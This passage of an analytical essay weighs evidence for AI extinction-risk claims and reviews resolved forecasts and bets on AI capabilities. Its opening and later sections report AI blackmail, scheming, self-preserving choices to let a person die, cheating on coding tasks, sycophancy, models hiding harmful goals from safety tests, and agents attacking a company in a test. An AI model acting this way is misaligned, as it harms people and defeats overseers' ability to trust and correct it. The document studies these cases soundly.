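Yudkowsky and Soares do cite some evidence from real AIs. Their online appendix lists six cases that they think look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts:

- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 engaged in blackmail and scheming.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a hypothetical scenario.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
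- Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is human behaviour, and point out that Hitler was a real person. S.K., a LessWrong member who answered their essay, thinks some of it is stranger than that. One ChatGPT model developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post messages about it on Reddit. By S.K.'s account, Grok's outburst didn't require a deliberate attack, because it followed an instruction from xAI's own staff not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

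Neither side said in advance which behaviour would count as alien, so calling AIs alien can't resolve much of the dispute. The label also may not matter, since, as S.K. observes, keeping AIs with human drives safe could be as hard as stopping Germans from supporting the Nazis would have been.

The six cases are better evidence against the view that it is easy to make AIs nice. Suppose that misbehaviour on this scale had a 90% chance if the theory of alien drives is true and a 40% chance if making AIs nice is easy. The misbehaviour would then favour the theory of alien drives by 2.25 to 1 (0.90/0.40). But if companies had released AIs for years without such cases, that would have favoured the view that making AIs nice is easy by 6 to 1 (0.60/0.10). Yudkowsky and Soares therefore can't treat the six cases as confirmation and dismiss the good behaviour of current AIs as uninformative, because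 if misbehaviour supports a theory, good behaviour must weaken it.

Barnett and colleagues say that the theory makes no testable predictions about current AIs, but also that it would "most naturally predict" plots that people have rarely, if ever, caught. If the second statement is right, the theory can be tested, and the evidence so far counts against it.

### Extinction forecasts without a track record

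In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) describe three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and argue that none of them works for AI extinction.

A forecaster can estimate a probability from past cases, as an insurer does with drivers of the same age in the same city, but no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough. A forecaster can also calculate from a reliable theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate the chance of an impact of a size nobody has observed. There is no comparable theory of how AI will develop or whether people will lose control of it.

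The third option is to rely on judgement, but estimates differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament that paid participants to persuade each other, though few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

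Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions does little to show whose estimates of catastrophe to trust, because ordinary scores barely detect people who exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probabilities of events, which are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. One always states the true probability, and the other does too, except that she says 1% whenever it is lower. For a 95% chance that the first gets the better score, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under logarithmic scoring, or about a trillion under the Brier score.

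These figures are so large partly because the two people forecast different events, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough, or roughly 1,000 if every event also had a true chance below 1%. Such a test would be laborious but possible. It still wouldn't answer the more basic objection that skill at forecasting other rare events may not carry over to forecasting human extinction from AI.

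Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones because forecasters can build a record on them. In a reply, *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, defended probabilities as a complement to scenario planning and as a way to see who predicts AI progress accurately. That seems right for milestones, but a good record on them is only indirect evidence about extinction. The question itself is also often unclear. In *varieties of doom*, a blogger describes sometimes putting "doom" at 12% while feeling that the word mixed several ideas.

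Doubt about the numbers doesn't show that the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the danger. In a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how they could be so confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. Part of their answer is the political principle that people who want the state to limit others' freedom must justify their estimates first. This principle is reasonable for making laws, but it isn't evidence about what AI will do.

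### Hard to test and impossible to test

A claim can be falsifiable in principle but too dangerous to test. If a pharmacologist says that two drugs taken together always kill the patient, one survivor would refute her, but no ethics committee would approve the trial. The claim in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is similar. It would be false if somebody built a superintelligence with current methods and people were still alive decades later, but running that experiment would risk killing everyone.

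The claim therefore has content, and being hard to test is not evidence that it is false. But the pharmacologist would still need a reason for her confidence, such as tests on animals or knowledge of how each drug affects the heart. Barnett and colleagues ask for similar support for claims about AI.

Some readers think Barnett and colleagues ask for the wrong kind of evidence. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where their essay also appeared, argued that many dangerous behaviours won't appear until AIs are very capable, and that people have to rely on logic until then. The commenter reasoned that if a person can already think of a way to deceive an AI's trainers, a future AI presumably could too.

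This is a good reason to take the arguments seriously, but some of their premises are about how training works, and evidence can support or weaken those. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which nobody could have expected to produce a love of ice cream. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can change only an animal's genes, while training adjusts every connection in an AI's network, so an AI's behaviour should follow its training much more closely. Another commenter replied that developers have less control than this comparison suggests, because they choose only a simple measure of success and a rule for adjusting the network. Researchers can study how closely existing AIs follow their training in unfamiliar situations without building a superintelligence.

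Yudkowsky has also answered complaints about a lack of predictions by saying that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. His supporters give the example of a strong chess program, whose moves a spectator can't predict although it will almost certainly beat a human. But people are confident it will win because it and similar programs have already won thousands of games. Predicting an endpoint also usually implies something about the path. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth, for example, can tell other astronomers where to look for it next month.

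### Predictions that both sides share

Suppose two engineers are watching water rise behind a dam. One thinks the dam will burst when the water reaches the top, and the other thinks it will hold. Both expect the water to keep rising, so every new measurement fits both views. Neither engineer has made a prediction about the water level that could count against their own view and in favour of the other's.

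People who fear AI catastrophe argue that the demand for falsifiable predictions applies equally to their critics. Critics can't fault them for predicting nothing distinctive about the next few years unless the critics have made distinctive predictions themselves. This seems correct, but it doesn't justify confidence on either side. A confident optimist compares as poorly with testable science as a confident pessimist does.

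How well a prediction tests a view also depends on what people with rival views expected. Many people once doubted that general AI would arrive in their lifetimes, or expected narrow tools that would not act on their own. People who feared catastrophe predicted general systems that act as agents, and they could have been wrong. Suppose they gave such systems a 50% chance of appearing by now, while the doubters gave 10%. If the systems appeared, that would favour the view of those who feared catastrophe over the doubters' view by 5 to 1.

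The evidence does little to separate that group from optimists who also expected capable AI. Ray Kurzweil, for example, predicted rapid progress towards human-level AI but thought it would benefit humanity. The success is a reason to take forecasts of powerful AI more seriously, but it doesn't show whether powerful AI will be deadly.

The same caution applies to predictions that AIs would find unwanted ways to score well. Someone on the forum pointed out that researchers knew about this by 1998, before MIRI existed. In a paper from that year, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point. Barnett and colleagues themselves list such "reward hacking" among the most plausible future risks. More examples would show that the problem persists, but both sides already expect that.

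### From weak systems to the first dangerous one

Yudkowsky and Soares think that the evidence changes abruptly when an AI first becomes strong enough to kill everybody. On their view, developers' safety methods must then "work after the gap, on the first try", and success with weaker AIs is a poor guide to what happens next.

Barnett and colleagues doubt that the gap is so sharp. They point to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar stage, when people can still find and correct faults. OpenAI made its models much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, observing what went wrong and fixing it.

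S.K. replies that no existing AI can survive without people or take over, so even one with hostile goals would gain nothing by trying. The most advanced models can probably also detect when somebody is testing them. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* adds that a goal can be useful for years before it becomes dangerous. An AI whose only goal was to increase a company's revenue might serve the company well until it had enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that harm everyone else.

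Past deaths from AI don't help much either. titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend based on them would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe current AI, not the technology people fear.

The colleague with the cookies is a weak comparison for the same reason. Office workers almost never poison each other despite having many chances, but no AI has yet had a chance to take over the world.

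Still, the record of current AIs is some evidence. If optimists and pessimists both expected AIs this weak to show no sign of wanting to take over, and optimists were only somewhat more confident of this, a clean record slightly favours the optimists. It should count for more as AIs become powerful enough to gain from a takeover. Pessimists might answer that stronger AIs will also hide their intentions better. They should then estimate how likely researchers are to discover a hidden goal if one exists, because otherwise a clean record can never count against their view.

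### Rival predictions

Both sides have made some claims about the period before any catastrophe, although few have firm dates:

- Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in 2025 that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however people train it. Barnett and colleagues replied that November, "You do get what you train for." They really disagree, but nobody can test the first claim on current AIs without a definition of "mature".
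- S.K. quotes Yudkowsky as saying that AI companies have a decent chance of getting chatbot-induced psychosis under control with patches that "push the weirdness further from view". Barnett and colleagues also expect patches to work, and think they make AI safer. A fall in reported cases would fit both views.
- *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a series of AIs that begins in mid-2025. In S.K.'s summary, one that works as an autonomous researcher develops the wrong goals without anybody noticing, and its successor turns against its developers. Barnett and colleagues expect that in this middle period "we will be able to observe problems, iterate, and course-correct". Here the two sides do differ.
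- In November 2025 Barnett and colleagues wrote that the most plausible future risks "are those that have direct precedents in existing AI systems". Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to do things no AI has done before, such as inventing new biotechnology. This is a real difference if somebody lists the precedents now. Otherwise almost any new deception could count as having one.
- Gyges wrote in 2026 that modern AI is "largely scale- and energy-bottlenecked, not design bottlenecked", so it can't improve itself explosively in a basement. This contradicts the older warnings, but not those that expect the danger to come from large data centres. Gyges says that much more efficient computers or algorithms are plausible and would be a reason to worry.
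- In a 2026 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a sceptic put the chance that one being will dominate all others within ten years below 0.001%. He offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines for advanced AI. His figure is far below those of most people who fear catastrophe, but it names no earlier event that would change his mind.

The disagreement over hidden goals in *AI 2027* is the most promising one to test. Suppose a believer in that scenario gives a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, a major developer will find that one of its leading models passed its safety tests while hiding a harmful goal. An optimist who trusts the tests gives 15%. The discovery would favour the believer by 4 to 1 (0.60/0.15), and its absence would favour the optimist by about 2.1 to 1 (0.85/0.40). These numbers are invented, but the calculation would work with any the two sides published.

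According to S.K., *AI 2027* also states that its story would be "importantly different and more optimistic" if the first AIs to automate AI research still reasoned mostly in honest, readable English, because developers would then find it much easier to notice bad goals. Gyges could not find this kind of statement among believers in inevitable doom. But *AI 2027* is only one story of how a catastrophe could happen, so if its predictions failed, that would count less against Yudkowsky and Soares's book than against the scenario itself.

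Unless both sides state numerical forecasts beforehand, each can cite the same event as support for its view. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. A pessimist can cite the attack as further alarming behaviour, and an optimist can say that people noticed the problem while AIs were still weak enough to correct.

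### What "AI will be safe" rules out

The claim that AI will be safe has the same need for detail. Herman Cappelen and his co-authors sort the ways in which humanity could survive into four "survival stories". Each one rules out different observations:

| Why people survive | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity | AIs that outperform people at most of the skills needed to gain and keep power |
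| Governments ban dangerous AI research in time | A major country or company that carries on regardless |
| Powerful AIs have goals that leave people alive | Capable AIs that keep pursuing harmful goals after developers try to train them out |
| People detect and stop dangerous AIs | Serious faults that pass every test, or that developers find but can't correct |

Barnett and colleagues' argument relies mainly on AI systems having harmless goals and on people being able to correct mistakes. It would be weakened if successive models became harder to correct despite serious efforts. They expect incidents and think developers will learn from them, so one embarrassing incident would not count against their argument.

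Cappelen and his co-authors argue that each story faces serious challenges and that strong optimism about all of them is unjustified. Svarc, replying in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, asks whether those challenges make high confidence in each story unreasonable. An optimist needs only one of the four stories to be true. If each has an independent 50% chance of being true, the chance that all four fail is about 6%.

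An optimist with several stories can therefore become as hard to refute as a pessimist with several arguments. If AI turns out to be powerful enough, he can rely on a ban, and if the ban fails, on the AIs' goals. Moving from one story to the next is legitimate as long as he raises his estimate of the risk. Ruling out one of the four stories doubles the risk to 12.5%, and ruling out two raises it to 25%. An optimist who still says 6% after losing two stories is doing what Gyges accuses believers in doom of doing.

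## Bets and forecasts about AI capabilities that have been decided

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are easier to check than forecasts of catastrophe, and many capability forecasts made since 2021 have now reached their target dates. People who bet on slow progress have mostly lost. Several people who expected very fast progress have also been wrong about the timing, though few of them had money at stake.

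### Seven milestones

In April 2022 someone wrote on LessWrong that there was more than a 30% chance of AI becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years, and that leaders of the effective altruism movement should raise the alarm. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, thought this was strongly overstated. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they offered to bet that no more than one of seven milestones would occur by a set date. The table lists the milestones with Barnett's later comments.

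| Milestone | What Barnett thought afterwards |
|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Guessing scores 25%, and the trend pointed to 90% within a few years |
| A training run of more than 10^30 operations, or one costing $1 billion at cloud prices | The existing trend would reach this in time |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems needed only routine methods |
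| Over 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test | Incorrect programs could pass |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Others may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot that reliably washes and puts away dishes at close to human speed | Probably still a sound prediction |
| Tesla's self-driving software making less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

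Barnett and Besiroglu made two bets. Tomás B., a LessWrong user, staked $500 against their $500 that at least two milestones would occur by 1 January 2026. Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against their $500 that at least two would occur by 1 January 2030. Barnett and Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even on the bet with Helm-Burger, so they could accept it without being confident that progress would be slow. Barnett said at the time that he expected to lose it.

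Some readers thought the offer did not address the view it was meant to challenge, because someone could give dangerous AI a 30% chance within seven years and still think it less than 50% likely that two of these milestones would occur by 2026. Barnett replied that he would be baffled if AGI were close while AI still struggled with driving, housework and mathematics word problems. Another reader answered that an AI might rule every country on Earth without being able to wash dishes.

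Barnett was surprised that so few people accepted, and a reader wondered whether people believed what they said about short timelines. The poor return is a simpler explanation. Helm-Burger had to commit $1,500 for almost eight years to win $500, which is less than 4% a year even if he was certain to win.

That summer a Google language model did far better on MATH than earlier models had. Barnett lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. But he said his main conclusion was that MATH was surprisingly easy, not that language models were surprisingly good at mathematics. He had only just looked through the problems. He also pointed out that the earlier record of 6.9%, which had made the test look hard, came from a version of GPT-2, a small and outdated model. A reader offered to bet on a replacement for MATH that Barnett thought fairer, but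 he declined, saying he didn't know of a good one.

Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4 and almost three years before the earlier deadline. Nobody had yet shown that AI had reached two of the milestones. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but Barnett doubted that it had passed 80% in all 57 subjects. He conceded because he thought he would very probably lose, and that any win would be on a technicality. Besiroglu conceded that December. One of the winners reserved the right to return the money if events unexpectedly went the other way, and later reported that Barnett and Besiroglu had both paid.

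In *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett gave two reasons for expecting to lose. His timelines had been too long, and he had failed to notice that existing trends already implied he would lose. The second mistake alone would be little evidence about AI, but Barnett also moved his forecasts earlier. His median date for AI to transform human life went from about 2070 to 2047, and his median date for an AI that scores very highly on college exams went from about 2030 to 2025.

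A reader urged Barnett to accept that dangerous AI would probably arrive by 2029. Barnett refused because he saw a large gap between AI passing tests and AI reshaping society, which regulation or war could delay. The milestone results give this distinction some support. Three years after the offer, a reader noted that AI had passed the benchmark and mathematics milestones but not the dishwashing robot and Tesla ones.

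### Olympiad gold

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both worried about AI, had already disagreed about its chances at the Olympiad, a contest in which the world's best school students attempt six hard problems over two days. They debated the pace of AI progress in late 2021. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had competed in the Olympiad, gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025 and a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem at any Olympiad in that period. Yudkowsky gave AI at least a 16% chance of winning gold, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

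Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility instead of money. Yudkowsky gave an AI gold medal a 16% chance, twice Christiano's 8%, so a gold would earn him one bit of credit. If no AI won gold, the result would favour Christiano by only about 1.1 to 1 (0.92/0.84).

Christiano also said in advance how a gold medal would change his views, much as Tetlock had asked his experts to do. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. By Bayes' rule, this implies he thought a gold medal was about twice as likely if such AI was coming by 2040 as if it wasn't. He would also raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt jump in AI abilities, from 30% to 50%.

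Before the July 2025 contest, he posted rules for judging the result on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market that uses play money:

- The developers must have built the system before 15 July 2025, and must not adjust it after seeing the problems.
- The system has 4.5 hours for each day's problems.
- It can write its proofs in ordinary language, but gets no partial credit.
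- Christiano will accept a company's own grading if it looks defensible.

That month Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems. According to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, three former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs and agreed on 35 points out of 42. That was just enough for gold, as the research organisation Epoch AI noted in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025). A reader of Christiano's post reported that the market had resolved to yes, with Christiano confirming the result. The IMO Grand Challenge, on which the two men had based their forecasts, also required developers to release the AI publicly before the contest. Yudkowsky had objected to that condition in 2021, and Christiano's rules left it out.

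Yudkowsky won, but he had also thought a gold medal unlikely. His Brier score on the question was 0.71 and Christiano's was 0.85, both much worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast would have scored. Traders on Manifold came closer. Soon after the market opened in 2022, one of them pushed the price down from 58% to 40% because he thought it was too high. Christiano's doubts about the hardest problem proved correct, since both companies' models failed to solve problem 6.

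Epoch AI argues that the medals showed little AI progress, because the five problems that AI solved were no harder than ones it could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. Christiano had also warned that the bet mostly tested a single intuition about automated theorem proving, a field he had never worked in.

In comments on Manifold before the contest, he blamed his low number partly on a tendency to overestimate the difficulty of familiar tasks. He also thought he had wanted to stay consistent with his first guess, which was even lower. But he didn't think these biases were the main explanation. He wrote that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

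### Litt's early concession

Besiroglu was on the winning side of the next mathematics bet. In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, was on social media mocking exaggerated claims about AI when Besiroglu proposed a wager. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Besiroglu staked $250 against Litt's $750 that by 2030 an AI would be able to write a paper good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. At those odds, Litt could expect to profit only if the chance of AI reaching that level by 2030 was below 25%.

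Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, gives the terms in more detail:

- The best models of March 2030 must be able to write number theory papers as good as those that *Annals* published in 2025.
- They must do new research on their own, without detailed mathematical guidance.
- Each paper can use up to $100,000 of computing.
- The AI must be able to repeat the achievement, unless it does something as important as proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.
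- Litt decides whether the AI has succeeded.

Letting Litt, one of the two bettors, judge the result is risky, but he said he would lean towards giving Besiroglu the win if the situation was unclear. He also called the terms an imperfect proxy for their real question, whether AI would become better than top mathematicians at research. He foresaw that a model might write great papers in some parts of number theory and not in others.

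Litt was still cautious in July 2025, after the Olympiad results. In a comment quoted on Willison's blog (2025), he said that contestants spend an average of 1.5 hours on each problem, while good research takes months or years. By February 2026 he expected to lose the bet. In a statement reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), he said he had misjudged even the models that already existed, although this had affected the mood of his comments more than their content. That winter, AI was also tested on ten research problems in First Proof. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reported that it seemed to have solved as many as eight at least partially, which was better than Litt had expected.

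On 1 August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from its unreleased model Astra. OpenAI said each result solved a long-standing open problem or made substantial progress on one. Litt conceded within days, less than 18 months into a five-year bet.

The condition for losing had not been met. Litt told Be Giant that "it still has not happened", but that he expected it very soon. The OpenAI results left several of the terms in doubt. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company as saying that people worked with the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, so it had not produced the papers alone. The cost looks well within the bet's budget. Willison (2026) understood OpenAI to have spent less than $2,000 on each solution, a price at which the budget would cover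 about fifty attempts per paper, though he noted that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had tried without success. In *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, complained that OpenAI had revealed little about its methods and badly needed a success.

Litt explained that he had misjudged both the speed of progress and the skills the task required. In 2025 the models had far more knowledge than any mathematician but weren't doing good mathematics, so he concluded that they lacked some essential abilities. They acquired some of those abilities sooner than he expected, and others turned out to be unnecessary. He thinks the models still lack many of the skills a human uses but compensate with superhuman strengths elsewhere.

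Litt had also assumed that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. He now thinks this is "definitely not true", because the models' best work covers only a small part of what mathematicians do. Besiroglu's win therefore doesn't show that AI has surpassed top mathematicians at research in general. It is still a large surprise by Litt's own odds, since a 25% chance spread evenly over five years implies only about a 7% chance in the first 17 months.

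The Riemann hypothesis was proved in November 2026. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Levent Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's Claude, and that independent mathematicians checked its 17 million lines of code with several proof-checking programs. Some forecasters had recently expected the problem to remain unsolved until 2035, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Besiroglu would have won the bet if an AI had proved the hypothesis autonomously, but this proof doesn't qualify because Alpöge worked on it too.

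### The 2022 tournament

A few bets between individuals can't show whether experts in general underestimated AI. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which produced the extinction estimates of 3% and 0.38%, is better evidence. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

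Four of those questions were about how well AI would do on tests. The table shows the average probability that each group gave to the actual outcome. QuALITY tests whether a model can answer questions about long passages.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio in the experts' favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
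| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but that would count much of the same evidence several times. Language models improved faster than people expected, which probably explains most of each of the four results. The true ratio may be closer to 4 to 1 than to 65 to 1.

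AI researchers also underestimated progress. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* quotes a post by the OpenAI researcher who announced the company's Olympiad result. He recalled that his doctoral adviser had asked him in 2021 to predict AI's progress in mathematics by July 2025. He predicted a score of 30% on the MATH benchmark and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

Both the superforecasters and the experts expected too much progress on climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they actually did. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so they were more accurate on AI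 but less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't clearly beat the trend rule. Tetlock's experts had also struggled to beat simple rules. The rules had an advantage here because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. But Barnett would also have avoided most of his mistakes if he had extended the trend lines before offering his bet.

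The correlations between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accuracy therefore didn't show whose views on long-run risks to trust, which the organizers had hoped it would. The superforecasters' good records are little reason to prefer 0.38% to 3% as the chance of extinction from AI, and their poor results on AI tests are little reason to prefer 3%.

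These data don't prove that short-run accuracy is useless for judging long-run forecasts. Many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, and none covered more than about three years. The next group of questions will be decided in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### Forecasts for 2025

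The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran a survey that asked people to predict what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 forecasters, most of them recruited through the site's newsletter and social media. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

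| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
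| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters did much better at predicting AI test results than the superforecasters of 2022, but their task was easier because they had to look only a year ahead. Some also answered after OpenAI had announced o3, a model that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%.

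Around a third of the people who answered each question also gave a range they were 80% sure would contain the result. On average, about 77% of these ranges contained it, so this group was well calibrated overall. The exception was revenue, where only 58% of the ranges contained the result.

People who expected human-level machines after 2030 forecast the AI test scores slightly more accurately than those who expected them sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. This makes sense if both groups expected similar scores and disagreed about what the scores meant. Ege Erdil, who founded Mechanize with Barnett and Besiroglu, has argued that AGI is decades away, but not because he expects slow progress on benchmarks.

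The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that it would raise the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, and it did. Many forecasters had doubted that AI could give much help to people with only basic training. OpenAI decides these ratings itself, so the outcome depended on the company's judgement as well as its models.

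The revenue forecast is the most interesting miss, because a group with unusually high hopes for AI underestimated its sales by almost half. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was out of date. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But revenue then grew almost fivefold, whereas many forecasters expected it to double or triple, and even tripling from $6.4 billion would have brought it to only $19.2 billion. AI companies' customers therefore spent more than expected, although sales figures don't measure how much those customers benefited.

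Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the survey. She reported on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her forecasts were too high for every AI test except FrontierMath and that she had "completely bombed" the revenue question with a forecast of about $17 billion. She first suspected that she had misread the question as asking for total revenue during 2025, which was close to $17 billion. She then realized that she must have simply multiplied the survey's starting figure by a growth rate, so a misreading couldn't explain the error. That figure was outdated, which explains part of the error, but her growth rate would still have produced too low a forecast, about $24 billion, from the correct one.

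Cotra's forecasts for 2026 resolve on 31 December. She listed five things she thought AI probably still wouldn't be able to do, and expected to be right about roughly four of them. One was writing a paper from scratch that was good enough for a leading journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. OpenAI's August results make that forecast look doubtful, although people helped to write them up.

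### Optimists who missed their dates

In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors graded the predictions their scenario *AI 2027* had made for 2025. They concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that pace continued, something the scenario expected two years after its publication would take about three. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, for example, but the best score at the end of the year was 80.9%. They found that most of the less measurable predictions were on track.

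This is a clear miss, but a smaller one than the superforecasters made in the opposite direction. The authors graded themselves, and someone else might have weighed the predictions differently. The scenario also wasn't every author's central forecast. Eli Lifland, a co-author, had a median date for AGI of around 2031, according to Epoch AI, so slow progress in 2025 counts less against his view than against the scenario.

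Amodei's forecast was further off. He predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by 10 September 2025, but Redwood Research estimated that AI wrote only about half of the code Anthropic merged that October. His specific forecast was therefore wrong, though he was right that AI would soon write most of his company's code, and a forecast of 10% would have been less accurate.

Elon Musk made a much bolder prediction in March 2024, when he wrote that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". That December he called it "increasingly likely" that AI would exceed any single human's intelligence "by the end of 2025". He named no test, so he could always point to something that AI does better than everyone, such as recalling facts, but on any ordinary reading he was wrong. In July 2025 the best models failed an Olympiad problem that several teenagers solved. In her forecasts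 for 2026, Cotra wrote that AI couldn't yet play a game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old, or organize a child's birthday party.

If "probably" means at least 50%, a sceptic who had said 5% would have given the failure of Musk's prediction at least 1.9 times the probability Musk did (0.95/0.50). That is moderate evidence against Musk's judgement of timing. In April 2024, Marcus offered him a $1 million bet on the prediction, but Musk didn't accept.

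### How the losers responded

Musk's response is an example of "off on timing", one of the defences Tetlock recorded. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, three weeks after his deadline, he said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and "no later than next year". The new prediction has the same undefined measure as the old one, so someone could repeat it every year without admitting a mistake.

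Amodei narrowed his claim, first to Anthropic and then to many of its teams. This has the same effect as the seven defences on Tetlock's list, though it isn't one of them. He could do it because he had never said whose code he meant.

*AI 2027* also said, in effect, that events were running late. Its version is more useful because it measured the delay, so readers can check whether the scenario falls further behind.

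Barnett at first made an excuse, saying that MATH had turned out to be easy. This was partly fair, because he had found real weaknesses in the test, but he had chosen it himself and probably wouldn't have complained if AI had kept failing. Within a year he was saying that his own reasoning had been poor on almost every milestone. Christiano had given a gold medal an 8% chance and could have said that unlikely things happen. Instead, he mentioned his own biases and said that AI had also progressed faster than he expected. Litt could have waited until 2030, or argued that the AI had needed too much human help.

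It would be unfair to conclude from these cases that people who expect slow progress admit their mistakes more readily. Barnett and Litt had agreed terms with named opponents, and Christiano had published rules for judging his forecast. Amodei was answering questions at a public event and Musk was posting on his own social network, so neither owed anybody a payment or an explanation. Both also run companies whose investors expect fast progress. Cotra and *AI 2027* also predict rapid progress, and both published their errors voluntarily.

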